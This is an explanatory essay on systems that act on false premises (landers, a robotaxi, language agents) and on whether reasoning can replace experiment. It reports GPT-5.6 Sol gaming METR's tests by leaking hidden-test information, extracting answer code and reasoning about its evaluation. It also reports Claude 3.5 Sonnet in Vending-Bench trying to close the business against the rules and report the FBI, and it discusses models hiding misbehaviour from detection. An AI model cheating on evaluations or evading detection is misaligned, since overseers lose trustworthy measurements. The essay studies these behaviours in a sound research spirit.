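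An agent can also win without a true theory, as Opus 4.7 did on one level by luck. Luck can't explain how Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, and a false theory that wins one level will often fail on the next. The synthetic organism task had no later stage where a false theory could fail. If the stuck gene A also drove a gene C that did harm only when a certain signal was on, an agent that blocked gene B would cure the organism at first, but the organism would fall ill again when the signal came on. Repairing A would prevent the relapse. Adding a second stage in which the signal comes on would therefore let the outcome expose a wrong diagnosis. Testing Astra on the same organisms, with and without the ability to write programs, would show whether its skill at games extends to finding causes.

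## Failures that began with a false premise

False premises have led to the loss of two spacecraft and to severe injuries to a pedestrian. In all three cases, investigators used the machine's own data to reconstruct events almost second by second, and they found no broken part that explained the failure. Records of similar failures in language agents are less detailed and come mostly from the people who were using or testing the agents.

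### A lander that calculated it was underground

On 19 October 2016, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander called Schiaparelli crashed on Mars. In *EXOMARS 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reports the findings of the inquiry board he chaired.

During the descent, Schiaparelli estimated its orientation by dead reckoning. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and software added up the turns to estimate its tilt. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the craft swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second and briefly turned faster than the instrument could measure. The instrument set a flag to show that the rate was off the scale, and while the flag stayed on, the software calculated the tilt as if the craft were turning steadily in one direction at the highest measurable rate. By the end, the estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the craft were nearly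 upside down.

The engineers believed that the flag would stay on for only 15 milliseconds. A steady turn at 150 degrees a second, for example, adds about 2 degrees in that time and takes 1.1 seconds to add 165 degrees.

The error did no harm until the radar came on nearly a minute later. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the craft's own axis, and the software converted this to a height:

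altitude = radar distance × cos(tilt)

By then the craft was hanging almost straight down, so its true tilt was close to zero and the cosine close to 1. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, which turns a distance of 3.7 km into an altitude of −3.6 km. The software did not check whether a negative altitude was possible.

The software compared the radar readings with its own estimates, and they disagreed for more than five seconds. The engineers had planned for a disagreement, but only as a sign of a faulty radar. Because the craft couldn't land without the radar, they had set the software to start using it anyway after a time limit. The software therefore combined a correct distance with a false tilt and released the parachute far too early.

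The craft then fired its thrusters, which were set to stop when its total energy fell below a certain level. That total included the energy due to height, and at the mistaken height of −3.6 km on Mars this is about −13,000 joules per kilogram. Even a speed of 100 metres a second adds only 5,000. The condition for stopping was therefore met from the start, and the thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The craft had already switched on the systems meant for use on the surface when it fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

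A check found that the software had done what its specification required. Its reasoning was close to logically valid, since a craft that really was below ground would have had no use for a parachute or thrusters. The false premise was the tilt. The radar's echoes from the ground were evidence against it the whole time, because an upside-down craft would have pointed its radar at the sky and received none.

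Tolker-Nielsen recommends several simple checks, such as rejecting any altitude below zero. The board thought the craft could perhaps have landed despite the error if its software had included a backup procedure that used the radar to work out the tilt.

Nobody expected the craft to swing so fast because ESA's simulations left out the way a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speed. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the same descent with a more detailed model, many runs exceeded the instrument's limit. Running ESA's simulation more times would not have helped, because every run omitted the same effect, much as A-Lab's calculations all omitted disordered crystals. The engineers also never tested the instrument beyond its limit after the supplier delivered it, and they had no record of how long the flag actually lasted.

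The board judged that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and nobody would have discovered the other weaknesses. A successful landing would have seemed to confirm the parachute model even though the model was wrong. For the next ExoMars lander, the board recommended better parachute models, tests of worst cases and a design that can tolerate an instrument going off the scale. That lander has not yet flown, so no landing has tested these changes.

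### A crater rim that resembled a sensor fault

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R craft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. The craft estimated its altitude from its own measured motion and used a laser rangefinder to correct the estimate. SpaceNews reports that the estimate and the rangefinder readings had converged early in the descent.

According to ispace's (2023) analysis of the flight data, the craft flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and its measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was right, because the ground had dropped away. But the software had a filter that rejected any reading too far from its estimate, to keep a broken rangefinder from upsetting the landing. The filter treated the jump as a fault, and the software ignored the rangefinder from then on, which is equivalent to setting the Kalman gain K to zero.

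The craft then slowed to less than 1 metre a second and was upright. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and ispace believes that it then fell. On the Moon, an object that falls from 5 km hits the surface at about 127 metres a second, or more than 450 km/h. ispace doesn't explain why the final altitude error was larger than the height of the cliff.

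A single jump in measured altitude can't show whether the rangefinder has broken or the ground has dropped, but later readings can help tell them apart. Beyond a cliff, a working rangefinder's readings fall smoothly as the craft descends, while a broken one's may stick at one value or jump about. Hakuto-R's software had stopped using the readings, so even a long, consistent series could not correct its altitude estimate. The craft also kept descending past its scheduled landing time with an estimated altitude of zero, which should have been impossible if the estimate was right.

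ispace could have identified the cliff before the landing attempt. It had moved the landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The filter's limit was based on a premise about how quickly the ground could rise or fall, which was false for the new route.

ispace said that it would change the software and simulate a wider range of conditions before its next missions. Its second lander crashed in June 2025, and this time the company traced the problem to the rangefinder, which produced valid readings too late. Engineers do have reason to guard against a bad rangefinder, so removing the filter altogether would not have been a safe repair.

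When a sensor disagreed with an internal estimate, the Schiaparelli lander's software began using the sensor, while Hakuto-R's rejected its readings. The estimate was wrong in both cases, but neither lander's software treated it as a possible source of the disagreement.

For Schiaparelli, Tolker-Nielsen suggests checking for sudden changes in altitude as well as negative values, because a craft can't go from an altitude of 3.7 km to below ground in one second. That check would have caught Schiaparelli's error, but a similar one made Hakuto-R's software reject correct data, since height above the ground can change by 3 km when the terrain does. A rule against negative altitudes is safer because it rejects only impossible values, not real changes that engineers didn't expect. However, it would not have prevented Hakuto-R's crash, because the craft's altitude estimate stopped at zero.

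### A car that drove on after a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

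The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm. Exponent found that the car moved off because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact it was meant to pull over to the outermost lane. There was a reason for pulling over, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* gives as reducing danger and disruption after a crash. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

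The software determined where an impact had occurred from where it had last tracked nearby objects. The woman was lying so low and close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with lasers, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

A second false premise contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

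The car drove on after its software misjudged where the impact had occurred. The software also lost track of her as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this made no difference to the car's response, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a person.

The car's sensors collected a good deal of evidence that something was badly wrong:

| Seconds from the car's impact | What the sensors recorded | What the car did |
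|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hitting the woman, on camera | Kept its speed, since it predicted no conflict with its own path |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel running over her, which set off the anti-lock brakes | Kept braking, and stopped at 1.78 |
| 0 to 8.8 | Her feet and lower legs, in the left camera's view | Briefly detected the legs but did not track them |
| 3.8 | A wheel slipping as her body resisted the movement | Kept going |
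| 5.8 | One wheel's rotation out of step with the others | Entered a fault mode and began to stop |

The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because of its wheel data, but the software never established that someone was underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that without the wheel data, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Koopman, a safety engineer, argues that the car should have needed a remote assistant's permission before moving again. Assistants in Arizona connected to its video and sound within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. The value-of-information calculation supports him, because waiting in the lane for a few more seconds would have held up some traffic, whereas moving with a person underneath was enormously harmful. Exponent also says that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before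 driving on.

The investigators are less convincing on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent says the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the other car struck her. Yet it also calculates that the car could have avoided contact by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The other car struck her 2.9 seconds before that contact, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react. That is little time for a person, who typically needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, but it should be enough for a computer. The software would have needed to anticipate that a collision in the next lane could throw someone into its own lane. It had predicted paths for the other car and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with its own path.

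The company also worked from a false premise that night. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The full video, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28. An engineer discovered the car's second movement from other data and told colleagues at 3:45. By morning the company's leaders knew, but they were preoccupied with correcting news reports that left out the other driver. According to the investigation that Cruise commissioned, staff played or tried to play the full video to officials that day and let it "speak for itself", without pointing out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

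In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records Cruise's statement that a car with the update would have stayed still in the same situation. The update addressed what the car does after a collision, but Koopman also objects that the car in effect forgot a pedestrian it had just seen another vehicle hit. Cruise has since gone out of business, so there will be no evidence from the road of how well the update worked.

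### A missing folder, late deliveries and the wrong year

Language agents can fail in the same way on much simpler tasks. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move his files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can give the file the missing folder's name, so each file replaced the one before it and only the last survived.

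The agent could have found the error by listing the folders before it moved anything. It looked only afterwards, when it couldn't find the files, and told Gupta, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." Gupta proposed that the agent read back the result of every command that changes something before relying on that result. This would have taken one extra command. He inferred his explanation from the session record, not from a formal inquiry, but it is clear enough that the agent treated having issued a command as evidence that the command had worked.

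Andon Labs saw a similar mistake in Vending-Bench, its 2025 simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business over many months. The agent orders goods from suppliers by email and restocks the machine when they arrive. Some agents assumed a delivery had arrived because they expected it by then, and tried to stock the machine with goods that had not come. They could have checked for the email that announces each delivery or looked up what was in storage.

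The original mistake often led to worse ones. In one run, the goods were late, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, only had to wait for the delivery email. Instead, it took the missing stock as a sign that the business had failed and decided to close it, which the simulation did not allow. When the daily fee continued, the model tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Each step makes some sense given the one before, since a continuing charge would have been suspicious if the business had closed.

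The agent observed that restocking had failed, which contradicted its belief that the goods were there. As with Le Verrier and Mercury, the result showed that something was wrong but not what. The agent wrongly revised its view of the business instead of its view of the delivery.

A third failure began with a belief that was true when the model learned it. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Google's Gemini 3, told it the date. Its training data ended before 2025, and it refused to accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images as proof, it accused him of faking them. Karpathy then realized that he had not switched on its search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the date, accepted it and apologized.

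The conversation was harmless, and the model's reasoning was partly sound. People do try to trick language models, and images can be faked. A user lying about the date could have supplied everything Karpathy supplied at first. The search results were much stronger evidence because he did not control their source. The model's mistake was to use the latest date in its training data as its guess for today's date. Models are always used after their training data ends, often by a year or more, so it should have treated a later date as likely before anyone offered evidence. Developers can avoid the problem by giving the model the current date at the start of each conversation.

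### What happened to the evidence

| Case | False premise | Evidence against it | Why it did not correct the error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli | The craft was nearly upside down | Radar echoes from the ground, and a negative altitude | A rule blamed any conflict on the radar |
| Hakuto-R | The rangefinder had failed | Its later readings | The software had stopped using them |
| Cruise | The car had hit something at its side | Camera images and wheel data | They did not change the classification |
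| Gemini CLI | The new folder existed | A list of folders | The agent did not look before moving the files |
| Vending-Bench | The goods had arrived | Delivery emails and the contents of storage | The agent acted before checking |
| Gemini 3 | The year was not yet 2025 | News articles, then search results | The model distrusted the user, and search was off |

The necessary evidence could have been obtained in all of these cases. Gemini 3 came closest to lacking it, because it had no independent way to check the date without the search tool. By contrast, the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective learned from hospital records that lacked the necessary evidence.

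The landers' software received the evidence but rejected or misinterpreted it. More of the same data would not have helped, because when data conflicted with the false estimate, each lander's software kept the estimate. Their engineers needed to allow for the estimate itself being wrong. In Cruise's case, the problem was how parts of the system were connected. One camera recorded the woman's legs throughout, but the software decided to pull over based on a position it had calculated before the impact. A better camera would have helped little unless the software also used its images to reconsider that decision.

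A single check at the right moment would have prevented the failures of Gemini CLI and the Vending-Bench agents. This kind of failure is the easiest to prevent, and developers can build the check into the tools so that it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. A tool that moves files can confirm that the destination exists, and a restocking tool can report what is in storage before it does anything else.

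All six cases are here because something went wrong, so they can't show how often systems fail in this way. Estimating that rate would also require counting the landings, journeys and file moves in which the premise was true, and those in which it was false but a check caught it. Nobody publishes an inquiry when a filter correctly ignores a broken sensor, so a rule that looks foolish in the one case that made the news may still be right on balance.

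Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that, without the software update, its cars might have had another crash this dangerous once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by then. If such crashes occur at random, the chance of at least one in 5 million miles is about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles and about 5% at one per 100 million, so a single crash is weak evidence for choosing between the two rates. Judging the Vending-Bench agents by their worst runs would also understate their overall performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started each run with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the simulation finished with $844.

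Each of these losses also had causes other than the false premise. ESA had removed backup electronics from Schiaparelli because it was short of money, and Tolker-Nielsen says that pressure to meet the launch date encouraged shortcuts in planning for failures. Cruise had allowed its cars to move after a collision without human approval. Gemini CLI was able to overwrite a user's files, and a backup would have made the mistake trivial. If the move command had been unable to replace an existing file, the agent would have received an error message when it tried to move the second file, before anything was lost.

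## Where observation is unnecessary, unavailable or misleading

The Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R landers both had readings that could have corrected their errors, so better reasoning would have helped more than more data. Some people think this holds for science in general, and that a strong enough reasoner would need very few observations. Others think experiments will limit the pace of discovery however good the reasoning gets.

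### Physics from three video frames

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, made the case for reasoning in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star per second, and each change is one bit of a message. The first part has 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive. It is a picture, and scientists have ten years to study it before the next one. They infer that the pictures show objects in five-dimensional space. They have to revise their physics considerably after the third picture, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders are aliens who think far more slowly than people do, and humanity eventually outwits them.

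The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The laws of physics are not very complicated, and people can invent the mathematics before they have a use for it. Bernhard Riemann worked out his curved geometries before Einstein needed them.
2. Observations contain far more information than people extract from them.
3. A mind that could think about each observation for much longer would extract more. Yudkowsky imagines our own civilization spending ten years on each frame of a video.
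4. So a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any person) connected to a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still rank Newton's theory higher.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what data can reveal, because one extra bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose the true law takes 1,000 bits to write down, and the reasoner halves a theory's starting probability for every bit of its length, so the law starts at 1 in 2^1,000. In the best case, 1,000 bits of data would make it a serious contender, and an uncompressed webcam image has millions. This weighting comes from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every theory a computer program could express. No real computer could carry it out, and Yudkowsky uses it only to show how high the limit is.

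In the best case, every bit of data helps tell theories apart. In a 2023 reply, titotal, a computational physicist, argues that frames of a falling apple are far less informative than that. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost nothing useful. An observer could learn a great deal from the first few frames of the apple, including that objects exist, move in three dimensions and perhaps accelerate. But frame 21 would add little to the first 20.

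Many theories also fit the same frames. The apple might accelerate because masses attract each other, because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture, which makes it look worse than the others. A video of two apples even seems to count against Newton, since they fall side by side and don't visibly move together. For apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the attraction is

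6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds this attraction would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the point.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls, but he needed purpose-built equipment shielded from air currents. Watching more apples could not replace that experiment, as the causal hierarchy theorem would suggest.

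The two pictures in titotal's post, which show an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made without Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. A mind that inferred general relativity from them would be wrong about the world they depict.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he said only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, and that its equations might look as simple as Newton's to a mind familiar with curved geometry. Titotal's spaceship alternative supports them. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, so a mind that considered the spaceship might take the same route. But Einstein also had decades of experimental results about light and electricity, which three frames of an apple don't contain. Having the right theory on a list also doesn't show that it is right. An unseen planet was only one possible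 explanation for Uranus's motion until Galle observed Neptune.

Real programs provide little support for the claim that a mind could learn a great deal from very little data. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (2009) is an online discussion of a program that looked for physical laws in measurements. One participant objected that its designers had told it to look for conserved quantities, and had picked the case because that hint would be useful there. Another, apparently Yudkowsky, called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim.

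Some things can't be predicted even by a mind that knows all the laws of nature. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that a mind with unlimited computing power would still face physical limits. Suppose errors in predicting a system double at every step. An error of a millimetre in the starting position then grows to about a metre after ten steps. More computation can't reduce that initial error, so to predict ten steps further with the same accuracy, the mind would have to measure the starting position about a thousand times more precisely.

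### How much measurement AlphaFold needed

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* sides with titotal and argues that a reasoner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. AlphaFold is the best real example of how much such reuse can achieve. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists often need to know the shape to understand what the protein does. Measuring a protein's shape can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google's DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts it from the order of the amino acids.

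In a blind test that year, the organizers gave competing teams proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which no laboratory could have measured in that time.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 measured structures, which laboratories had been adding to a public archive since 1971. It has since released more than a thousand times as many predicted structures. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in large sequence databases, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives.

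Extra computation improved AlphaFold's accuracy without any new measurements of protein shape. DeepMind had an early version predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, then added the confident predictions to the training data. This supports Yudkowsky's second premise, since the existing data contained more than biologists had extracted. But AlphaFold started with half a century of measurements, and DeepMind needed new ones to show that it worked. It is also less reliable on questions that the archive covers poorly, such as how a single mutation changes a protein's stability.

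### Whether experiments set the pace

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called "thinkism". He was responding to a forecast that the first AI smarter than people would take only hours to work out how artificial proteins fold, then order some by email and have a self-assembling nanomachine two days later. Kelly replied that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading all the literature and thinking about it. Somebody has to run experiments, which can't go faster than the cells themselves. A simulated cell can run faster, but people would have to test the simulation against real cells in real time. He also claimed that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would know nothing new without a particle collider.

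That last claim is too strong. Le Verrier located Neptune and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit using observations that already existed. AlphaFold has since solved much of one of the problems that Kelly said would take longer. He is more convincing about ageing and drugs, where an experiment takes as long as the body takes to respond.

If a research project spends 80% of its time waiting for experiments and 20% thinking, an AI system that made the thinking instantaneous would make the project only 1.25 times as fast, because the waiting would remain. Making it ten times as fast would also require cutting the waiting to an eighth, by choosing better experiments, running them side by side or replacing some with predictions.

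In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that powerful AI could speed up biology about tenfold, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He expects practical limits, such as the time needed to build hardware and run biological experiments, to prevent a superintelligence from transforming the world within days. He finds it equally implausible that real-world data limits progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. He proposes asking how much additional intelligence helps with each kind of task, given what else the task requires, and expects the answer to vary a lot between fields.

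In the online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, some readers think Amodei concedes too much. One objects that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Another suggests that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. The chemistry projects with Molecule.one support this for reactions that a robot can run by the thousand, but they don't show how to shorten a ten-year study of a drug's side effects.

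Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of the delay comes after the discovery. They separate invention, innovation (turning the invention into a useful product) and diffusion (its spread through society), as explained in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do. A model's test scores are also a poor guide to whether a product built on it is useful, as Narayanan points out in a talk on the paper, so people have to learn that by using the product.

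*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor defend their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They think it is hard to find middle ground with *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how technology causes social change.

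These writers partly answer different questions. Yudkowsky asks what a mind could infer, Kelly and Amodei ask how fast it could make discoveries, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how fast society would adopt them. Kelly and Amodei disagree directly about how much better reasoning can shorten the wait for results. The answer probably depends on the problem. AlphaFold greatly shortened the wait for protein shapes, but a trial that measures survival after five years still takes five years.

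### Late, rare and irreversible outcomes

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from measured consequences, but this works only if the consequences arrive in time. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives leaded petrol as a case where they did not. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use, so he argues that laboratory tests could not have revealed the problem.

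People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous when it was added to petrol in the 1920s. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the following year medical experts warned about the exhaust. Nobody could yet measure the effect on the public, but people could have acted on what they already knew about lead. When feedback is slow, reasoning from older evidence is often the only protection available, although people can ignore that evidence.

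Showing that a failure is rare takes very many trials. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than p requires about 3/p trials without one. To show that crashes as dangerous as the one in San Francisco happened less than once in 100 million miles, Cruise's cars would have had to drive about 300 million miles without one, roughly sixty times as far as they had driven. A major software change would also make the earlier miles less relevant.

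Engineers can stage rare events, for instance by throwing a dummy in front of a test car. This produces evidence much faster than waiting for them, but only about dangers somebody has thought of.

Simulators make it possible to rehearse events that are too rare or destructive to try. They can also contain important errors, as when ESA's simulations left out the pulsing of a parachute. A common precaution is to vary the simulator's settings at random, so that a controller has to cope with a range of conditions. If a robot practises on simulated floors with friction coefficients between 0.3 and 0.9, it will probably manage on a real floor at 0.5, even if nobody has measured that floor's friction, but it may well fall on ice at 0.1. Randomizing the friction also doesn't prepare the robot for effects that the simulator omits, such as the movement of a loose carpet.

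Some outcomes teach a lesson too late for anyone to apply it. Wentworth imagines someone who asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator. It works, and the user publishes the plans without asking whether people could turn the design into a bomb. By the time the user learns that they could, the plans have spread widely. Testing the generator would have confirmed that it produced power but would not have revealed the danger.

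### A score that depended on how testers counted cheating

Feedback can also be fast, frequent and reversible but measure the wrong thing. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

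The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In some tasks, it hid code that would reveal information about the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

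| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different results. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, solves it honestly twice, cheats four times and fails four times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% (two out of six) without the cheating runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The first two rates put the 50% point below 16 hours, and the third puts it above. If few tasks are longer than 16 hours, the higher estimate depends on extending a curve well beyond the data. Leaving out the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

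A cheating run shows that the model broke the rules, but not whether it could have solved the task honestly, so the honest result is a missing observation. In the example, the honest success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The hospital records had the same gap, since they could not show how many of the 900 asthmatics would have died at home.

METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer rules might therefore improve the measurement, but testers would still have to detect the remaining cheating.

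### The dispute over trial and error in AI safety

Wentworth's essay is mainly about whether people can make powerful AI safe the way engineers improve most things, by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that humanity probably survives if this works, so most of the danger is in the cases where it fails, and safety researchers should focus on those.

Wentworth thinks simple causes lead to failure more reliably than a sudden jump in ability that leaves no time for a second attempt, or an AI system that behaves well in order to deceive its testers. He describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so nobody sees the errors any more and the customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards behaviour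 that people rate highly, similarly fixes some problems and hides others that the raters tend to overlook. Organizations hide problems from themselves all the time. He argues that humanity has survived this because they have not had the power to destroy it.

Anthropic took the opposite approach in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that science and engineering rarely progress quickly without close contact with the thing being studied, and that researchers who work from theory alone may worry about problems that never arise and miss the real ones. It added that some dangers appear only in large models, so safety researchers need access to the most advanced ones. Sam Bowman of Anthropic repeated this argument in *The Checklist* (2024). Building such models to study them may also speed up the development of dangerous ones, as Anthropic acknowledges.

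Anthropic also concedes part of Wentworth's case, that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour in today's models would not show which scenario is true, because we would expect it in both. Time is also short, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* forecasts rapid improvement in AI and calls for security and safety to improve equally rapidly.

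In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some reassurance from the model's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model shows much less misbehaviour, METR may become more worried, since the model may have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded incidents could therefore reflect better behaviour or better concealment. Telling which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get.

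Beren (2022), in *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds*, replies to Wentworth that people can influence whether alignment can be solved by iteration. He argues that hardly any major scientific problem has been solved without testing, so trying to solve alignment at the first attempt is close to hopeless, and effort is better spent on making trials safer. He suggests that developers keep some checks they never train against, and abandon the whole process if a model fails one.

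He compares repeated training to a familiar problem in statistics. Suppose a check wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time, and developers keep adjusting an unsafe model until it passes. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts, so the check may wrongly pass only 0.25% of unsafe models, which keeps the chance over 20 attempts below 5%. The correction limits passes that happen by chance, but it doesn't help if every version has a fault that the check can't detect, which is the case Wentworth worries about most.

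Max Harms, another alignment researcher, returned to the argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines a very careful team that starts with an AI system of roughly human ability, already fairly willing to accept correction, and improves it step by step. He puts the team's chance of avoiding disaster at about 11%, based on rough odds of surviving sudden jumps in ability, deception and confusion about the goal. He and Wentworth agree that the plan would probably fail, but disagree about whether anyone can be sure of it. Harms compares the problem to testing whether a student understands algebra, where no single exam is proof but harder and more varied exams add evidence. A commenter on the post objects that people who measure a substitute for what they care about often misunderstand how the two are related, and may not even update in the right direction.

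The algebra comparison works better for ability than for motives, because a student can fake an interest in algebra but not a correct solution. Despite the objection, indirect measurement can work when the law connecting the measurement to its target has been tested, as it had been when astronomers inferred Neptune's mass from its pull on other bodies. Nobody has a comparably tested law connecting an AI system's behaviour to its motives, and finding one would take experiments.

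### Staged trials, reversible actions and safety margins

A staged trial limits the harm a bad plan does before it is found to be bad. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of being harmful, and releasing it to everyone does 5 units of good if it is safe and 100 units of harm if it isn't. The expected value of releasing it to everyone immediately is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. If the developers try it on 1% of users first and stop when they see harm, the expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4.

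This assumes that the trial always exposes the harm. If it does so only 40% of the time, the result is

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 100) = −1.54

and the developers should not release the system at all. With these figures, the trial has to catch more than about 56% of harmful systems to be worth running. A short trial would miss slow harm like that of leaded petrol, and a small one would miss rare accidents. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently during it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the environment in which it was being evaluated.

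People can correct a reversible action without having accurately forecast its effects. Someone still has to notice the problem, and some effects outlast the reversal. A company can replace a faulty model with the previous version within minutes, but it can't recall a weapon design that the model has already published.

A safety margin protects against misjudging how large something will be. A bridge expected to carry 10 tonnes but built for 20 will survive a load of 18. Choosing the margin requires some idea of how large the errors can get, which has to come from observation. The flag on Schiaparelli's gyroscope may have stayed on about 70 times as long as its engineers expected, and few engineers would allow a margin that wide without testing the instrument first.
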